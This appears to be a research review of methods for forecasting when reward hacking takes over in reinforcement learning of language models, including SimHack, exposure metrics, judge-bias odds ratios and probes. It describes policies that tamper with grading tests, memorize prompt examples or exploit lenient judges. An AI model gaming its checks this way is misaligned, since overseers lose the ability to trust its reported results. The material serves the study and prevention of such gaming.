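Checking true reward every 50 steps can work well if the curve has a smooth, flat top, because a small overshoot loses little. In reinforcement learning on code, true reward can turn more abruptly. A policy may write honest solutions for a long time, then find a way to pass the tests without solving the problem and use it in most of its responses within a few dozen steps. Researchers have therefore tried to forecast when hacking will take over, in some cases before training starts. Most of this work uses a cheating detector in place of true reward. Hacking onset is the first training step at which the share of responses that are hacks reaches a set level.

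### How a rare exploit spreads

Most of these experiments use GRPO, which favors rare successes because it scores each response relative to the others in its group. Suppose a policy writes eight programs for a hard problem, and only one passes, by exploiting a flaw in the tests. After GRPO standardizes the rewards within the group, that program scores about 2.5 and each failure scores −0.35. If seven of the eight had passed, each of the seven would score only 0.35. GRPO therefore reinforces a lone exploit on a hard problem strongly, just as it would a lone correct solution.

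Steady growth from a low starting point can look like a sudden change. Suppose an exploit appears in 0.1% of responses, and each training step multiplies its odds by 1.1. Its share is only 3% after 36 steps, but it reaches 50% around step 73 and 90% by step 96.

The growth can also speed up. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, studied an idealized form of training against a verifier, the program that checks responses. They assumed that the verifier accepts every correct response but also some wrong ones, which they call hacks. If p is the share of responses that the verifier accepts, and q is the share of accepted responses that are hacks, the log odds of q change at the rate

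p(1 − p)(L + qD²).

D measures how much the parameter changes that favor hacks differ from those that favor correct responses. L measures whether learning to write correct responses instead of rejected ones also favors hacks, and it can be negative. With L = −0.1 and D = 1, hacks' share of accepted responses shrinks when it is below 10% and grows when it is above 10%. A run could cross this threshold by chance, or because L changes as the policy learns.

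Moya and colleagues also proved that the training record alone can't reveal hacking. The prompts, responses, verifier decisions and gradients would be the same whether the accepted responses were right or wrong. Any forecast therefore needs outside information about correctness, such as a more thorough set of tests or examples of known exploits.

### How SimHack works

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) forecasts hacking onset before a training run begins. It defines onset as the first step at which at least half of the sampled responses are hacks. If a run never reaches that level, the paper records its last step as the onset.

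Deng and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters on medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site. In the main environment, the policy could interfere with the tests that graded it. In the other, it could memorize the examples shown in the prompt. Either shortcut earned the same reward as a correct solution. A detector with access to a full set of tests labeled each response as correct, a hack or other. The 325 recorded runs covered 33 training recipes, produced more than 19.3 million responses and took about 9,000 GPU-hours.

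A recipe consists of the starting policy, the order of the prompts, and settings such as the learning rate and the number of responses per prompt. Even with the same starting policy, changing other parts of the recipe could substantially move the onset of reward hacking. The onset also varied between runs of the same recipe, so the researchers decided to forecast a range of training steps instead of a single step.

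SimHack replaces the language model with a table of probabilities and simulates training in four steps:

1. Estimate from sampled responses how often the starting policy gives a correct response, a hack or something else on each prompt.
2. Take the prompts that the recipe schedules next, and draw outcomes at random from their probabilities.
3. Weight each outcome by how its reward compares with the others for the same prompt, as GRPO does, and use the results to update the probabilities for every prompt.
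4. Repeat the second and third steps until the simulated run ends, then start again with new random draws.

The update works on log odds. If Δ is how far the log odds of hacking on a prompt have moved since the start, then, leaving out a smoothing term,

new Δ = (1 + ηA)Δ + ηb,

where η follows the learning rate. A strengthens or weakens the change so far, and b adds a new one. Both depend on the outcomes just drawn across all the scheduled prompts, so a hack on one prompt can raise the odds of hacking on another. Deng and colleagues estimate these effects from recorded runs by choosing the values that make the observed outcomes most likely.

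Random draws matter most while hacks are rare. If one response in 1,000 is a hack, a step with 16 prompts and 16 responses to each has a 23% chance of including at least one. With 64 responses to each prompt, the chance is 64%. This helps explain why runs with identical recipes can have different onsets, and it fits the finding that more responses per prompt can make onset earlier.

### How accurate the forecasts were

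For the main test, Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack to ten runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model, all with the same recipe. They then forecast onset for the 4-billion-parameter model under eight recipes, which changed the order of the prompts, the learning rate or the number of responses. They ran each of these recipes ten times, used five of the runs as a rival forecast, and checked both forecasts against the other five. They repeated the comparison with 100 random splits of the runs.

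| Measure | SimHack | Five real runs of the target recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in median onset | 11.3% | 23.5% |
| Rank correlation between forecast and actual onsets | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Loss for the 20th percentile of onset | 0.079 | 0.083 |

Onset varies so much that five real runs of the large model give only a rough estimate of the median. SimHack's simulation of a small model does better because it generates 100 runs per recipe.

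The average includes a recipe with a low learning rate, for which both methods had zero error, probably because none of those runs reached onset and the recorded value was always the last step. Without that recipe, SimHack is still clearly better, with an error of 12.9% compared with 26.9% for the other method.

Its advantage nearly disappears for the 20th percentile, the step that 80% of runs reach before reward hacking begins. A developer setting a cautious step limit would care more about this percentile than the median. The loss penalizes an overestimate four times as heavily as an underestimate of the same size, so a loss of 0.079 corresponds to setting the limit about 10% too late or 39% too early.

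The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours, the same as 2.7 average runs of the larger model, and each simulation afterward takes almost no compute. But the method also needs the starting probabilities. To estimate them for the main environment, Deng and colleagues sampled 1,024 responses to each of 992 problems, or about a million in total. That is about 20 times as many as an average training run of the larger model generates, although sampling takes less compute than training. A developer who wants to compare only two or three recipes might do better to run them than to simulate them.

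### Choosing the order of the prompts

Deng and colleagues designed prompt orders to delay hacking, used SimHack to pick four promising ones, and trained real models on them. The onset of hacking came 96.6% later on average than with four ordinary orders: random, easiest first, most hackable first and most hackable last. The share of correct, honest solutions before onset was 4.7% higher in relative terms. Across all eight orders, simulated and real onsets had a rank correlation of 0.79.

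The delay is large, but SimHack may not account for all of it, because people had already designed the orders to delay hacking. The comparison has no results for designs that the simulator rejected, so it doesn't show how much the screening added to the delay.

Starting with easy problems led to earlier onset of reward hacking than many of the alternatives did. The researchers suggest that this order leaves the hard problems for later, when honest solutions are rare and compete little with exploits.

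### Where SimHack's forecasts apply

SimHack's main limitation is that it needs the same pool of prompts in the reference runs and the target run. It fits separate numbers for each prompt, so it has none for a new prompt. It also needs reference runs that include the same loophole. Deng and colleagues fitted a separate simulator for the environment where models memorized examples, and they did not forecast hacking through a loophole missing from the reference runs.

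The forecasts also depend on a working detector. A developer who has one could penalize hacks directly, but Deng and colleagues warn that this may teach the policy to hide them. Forecasting avoids that problem but does not address hacks the detector misses.

The tests cover a roughly sevenfold increase in model size, but only within one family. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that GPT-OSS models generalized a tendency to hack from one coding problem to another much more readily than Qwen3 models did, so SimHack's estimates of how hacking spreads between prompts may not hold for other families.

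### Initial frequency as a predictor

A simpler forecast would use only how often the starting policy hacks. Deng and colleagues found this unreliable because a policy that hacked more at the start could take substantially longer to reach onset than one that hacked less. Other researchers have had more success with initial frequency in simpler settings.

In Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), researchers asked a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to write stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded it for using a particular word. They trained it for 100 steps with each word they tested.

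| Rewarded word | Share of stories with the word before training | Steps until half the stories used it |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 (47.7% at step 100) |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |

Rarer words took longer, but none was rare enough to be safe. The starting shares of the rarest words are imprecise. All six percentages are consistent with a sample of 640 stories, which would mean that "Tuesday" appeared in one story, "copper" in two and "ocean" in three. Estimating a rare exploit's frequency well enough to forecast its onset would take far more samples.

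Prime Intellect also kept the rewarded word fixed and changed the visible task. The word appeared in half the responses after 38 steps when the model had almost no chance of earning the visible reward, after 47 when the task was trivially easy, and after 77 when the model could improve gradually. Frequency can therefore predict the order of onsets when everything else stays the same, but the same exploit may spread twice as fast on a different task. *From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026) describes a related pattern in coding runs, in which models went back to solving problems honestly for a while, then returned to hacking when legitimate reward was scarce.

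In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) improved on using frequency alone by also measuring how often the exploit works. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on math problems, using AI judges that sometimes accept answers with no content. For each kind of empty answer, they calculated the exposure, which is the expected number of rewarded examples per training step. With 256 responses per step, a pattern that appears in 2% of responses and that the judge accepts 60% of the time has an exposure of about 3.1.

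In all 12 of the main runs where exploitation occurred, the pattern with the highest exposure took hold first. The pattern that the judge accepted most often came first in only six, and the most frequent pattern in two. Doubling the exposure roughly halved the number of steps until onset. These results included three judges that the researchers had set aside for testing. The researchers also recorded forecasts before ten further runs. In nine of them, the forecast was right about which pattern would come first, and onset fell within the predicted 90% range.

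The disagreement with SimHack arises partly because Lyu and colleagues date onset much earlier, when exploitation has risen by 5 percentage points and stayed there for two checks. Exposure describes the starting policy, so it should forecast the beginning of exploitation better than its later spread. In three of four further runs with a particular design, a second pattern had replaced the first by step 300. The second pattern had been rarer at the start, but the judge accepted it more often.

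Prompt difficulty also affected whether patterns took hold. On hard prompts, patterns with an exposure as low as 1.92 took hold, but on easy prompts none did, even at an exposure of 9.4. This fits the finding that prompt order changes when reward hacking starts, since the order determines when a policy trains on the hard prompts.

Lyu and colleagues had to plant the exploits by fine-tuning the policy on examples. Without that fine-tuning, only 19 of 174,760 responses contained any of the 14 patterns, and the policy showed no exploitation in 300 steps. Their test is therefore strong evidence about exploits that a policy already produces fairly often, but weaker evidence about very rare ones.

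### Onset under biased judges

A shortcut may also spread because it tends to appear in good responses. Wang, Hao and colleagues tested this in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), using AI judges that score responses against a written rubric. They trained Qwen3-4B on instruction-following and health questions, adding a bonus for one irrelevant feature per run, such as particular words or self-praise. They also tracked the score without the bonus.

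Hacking was counted as having started once the bonus had opened a large enough gap between the two scores and the feature had become common among high-scoring responses. It occurred in six of eight settings, starting between step 68 and step 478.

To look for an early sign, they calculated an odds ratio from the first 60 steps. This ratio divides the odds of the feature in successful responses by its odds in unsuccessful ones. If the feature appears in 30% of successes and 20% of failures, the ratio is (0.3/0.7)/(0.2/0.8), or 1.7. A ratio above 1 means that rewarding successful responses also tends to reinforce the feature.

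| Task | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio in the first 60 steps | Onset step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instructions | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Health | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health | Tone | 1.02 | 68 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |

Runs with higher ratios tended to start reward hacking earlier, with a rank correlation of −0.83. But there were only six runs, and two with similar ratios, 0.86 and 0.91, started hacking 210 steps apart, so the ratio can't be used to set a limit on training steps. The warning came only eight steps before the earliest onset and more than 400 before the latest. The relationship held when the researchers changed the size of the bonus, but they did not use it to forecast a new run. The method also requires knowing which feature to look for.

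The onset step is uncertain because it depends on the thresholds used to define it. Wang, Hao and colleagues tried 12 combinations of thresholds and reported the most common result. For the format bonus, the onset ranged from step 301 to step 443. A forecast that is accurate for one combination could be more than 100 steps off for another.

### Estimating exploit rates too low to observe

If an exploit appears once in a million responses, a sample of a few thousand will almost certainly miss it. EleutherAI tried to estimate such rates by starting the model's reasoning for it. The researchers fine-tuned a second copy of the model on exploits, gave the opening words of that copy's reasoning to the original model, and counted how often the original went on to exploit the tests.

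Each success counts for less than one, because the original model would rarely have written the same opening. The researchers weight each success by the opening's probability under the original model, divided by its probability under the copy. If these probabilities are one in a million and one in a thousand, each success counts as 0.001.

The method was tested on GPT-OSS-20b during fine-tuning on examples of exploits. Its early estimates were far too low. At the first checkpoint, the estimated exploit rate was 3 in a billion, but the measured rate was about 3 in 10,000. This is probably because the borrowed openings were about deliberate cheating, while most early exploits came from ordinary reasoning that happened to produce bad code.

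The slope of EleutherAI's estimates was more useful than their level for predicting which exploit types would later exceed a rate of 10%. Six of the 16 cases did. When each of these six was paired with each of the other ten, the slope up to about step 5 was higher for the case that later exceeded 10% in 90% of the pairs. By about step 14, it was higher in all of them. The average measured exploit rate was still below 1% at that point, and it was only 6.6% at step 44.

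This is an early warning, but the test was easy, as the researchers acknowledge. Only two of the ten negative cases came from the model trained on exploits. The other eight came from models trained on unrelated material, so the test mostly measured whether the slope differs between kinds of training. The model had not trained on the tested exploit types, but the copy that supplied the openings had. The method therefore needs working examples of each exploit it forecasts. Nobody has tested it in a reinforcement learning run.

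### Probing what the policy knows about its tests

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) looked for a warning of reward hacking in what the policy knew about how it was scored. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on programming problems with an incomplete set of tests that had three known loopholes. A complete set of tests provided the gold reward.

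At each checkpoint, they showed the policy the same solutions, all of which passed the incomplete tests but failed the complete ones. They asked it whether each solution was correct, whether a limited set of tests would accept it, and how it might pass without solving the problem. Two AI judges graded the answers from 0 to 5. The probe score is the share of solutions for which the policy got at least 4 on all three questions.

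The probe score passed 0.35 around step 124, giving about 40 steps of warning before hacking reached a sustained rate of 25% around step 164. The score also added information about future hacking beyond the current hacking rate. The hacking rate twenty steps later was 37% when less than 5% of responses were hacks but the probe score was high, and 25% when 15% to 30% were hacks but the score was low.

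The researchers call the 0.35 threshold descriptive, and they did not set it in advance and test it on a new run. They repeated the training with other model sizes and families. The smallest model ended with a low probe score and little hacking, while larger ones had higher scores and hacked more. But Llama 3 8B Instruct had the highest probe score in that comparison, 0.82, and hacked less than the other instruction-tuned models, so one threshold may not suit every model.

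A high probe score also doesn't mean that hacking is about to start. When Beigi and colleagues switched a policy to the gold reward partway through training, hacking fell from 40% to 3% while the score stayed near 0.73. After they restored the flawed tests, hacking rose to 25% within 22 steps. The score seems to measure the policy's ability to exploit its tests, and the reward determines whether the policy uses that ability.

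When they instead closed two of the three loopholes, the policy began using the third. Probe answers about that loophole improved 12 to 17 steps before its use increased. This is some evidence that the method can follow a change in the exploit, but all three loopholes were known and the policy was already hacking.

Beigi and colleagues also detected the same knowledge in the network's internal activity, 4 to 7 steps before it appeared in the answers. But they identified the relevant patterns at step 200, after hacking had taken over, and then looked for them in earlier checkpoints. To use this as a warning, a developer would need patterns from a previous run, and the researchers did not test whether the patterns carry over between runs.

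| Predictor | When it is available | Test outside the original setting |
|---|---|---|
| SimHack (Deng and colleagues) | Before training | Larger model and new recipes, with the same prompts and loophole |
| Initial frequency (Prime Intellect) | Before training | No forecast of a new run |
| Exposure (Lyu and colleagues) | Before training | New judges and new mixtures of planted exploits, with the same base model |
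| Odds ratio (Wang, Hao and colleagues) | After 60 steps | Different bonus sizes, but no forecast of a new run |
| Trend in estimated exploit rates (EleutherAI) | After about 14 steps of fine-tuning | Exploit types absent from the model's training, but not from the copy's |
| Probe score (Beigi and colleagues) | About 40 steps before onset | Similar patterns in other models, but no test of the threshold |

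### Onset and the peak of true reward

A correct forecast of hacking onset can still come too late for a developer who wants to stop training at the peak. In Beigi and colleagues' main run, the pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49% around step 100 and eventually fell to 12%. The probe score crossed its threshold 24 steps after the peak and 40 steps before hacking onset.

True reward fell first because the policy began writing programs that passed the incomplete tests but only some of the complete ones. Beigi and colleagues count a response as a hack only if it scores below 10% on the complete tests, so a detector using this definition would miss much of the early decline.

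True reward can also peak while clear-cut hacks are still a small minority. Suppose the verifier accepts 60% of responses and a fifth of those are hacks, so 48% of all responses are correct and 12% are hacks. If acceptance rises to 61% but the share of accepted responses that are hacks rises to 22%, only 47.6% of all responses are correct. In general, according to Moya and colleagues, correctness falls when the loss from the growing share of hacks exceeds the gain from higher acceptance. SimHack defines onset as the point where hacks make up half of all responses, and correctness can start to fall long before then.

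The gap between peak and onset also depends on what the detector counts as a hack. Deng and colleagues label a response as a hack if it weakens the tests, even when the program is correct, so the share of working programs could in principle keep rising after onset. SimHack also simulates the share of correct, honest responses, so it could forecast when that share peaks. Deng and colleagues did not report how accurate such a forecast would be.
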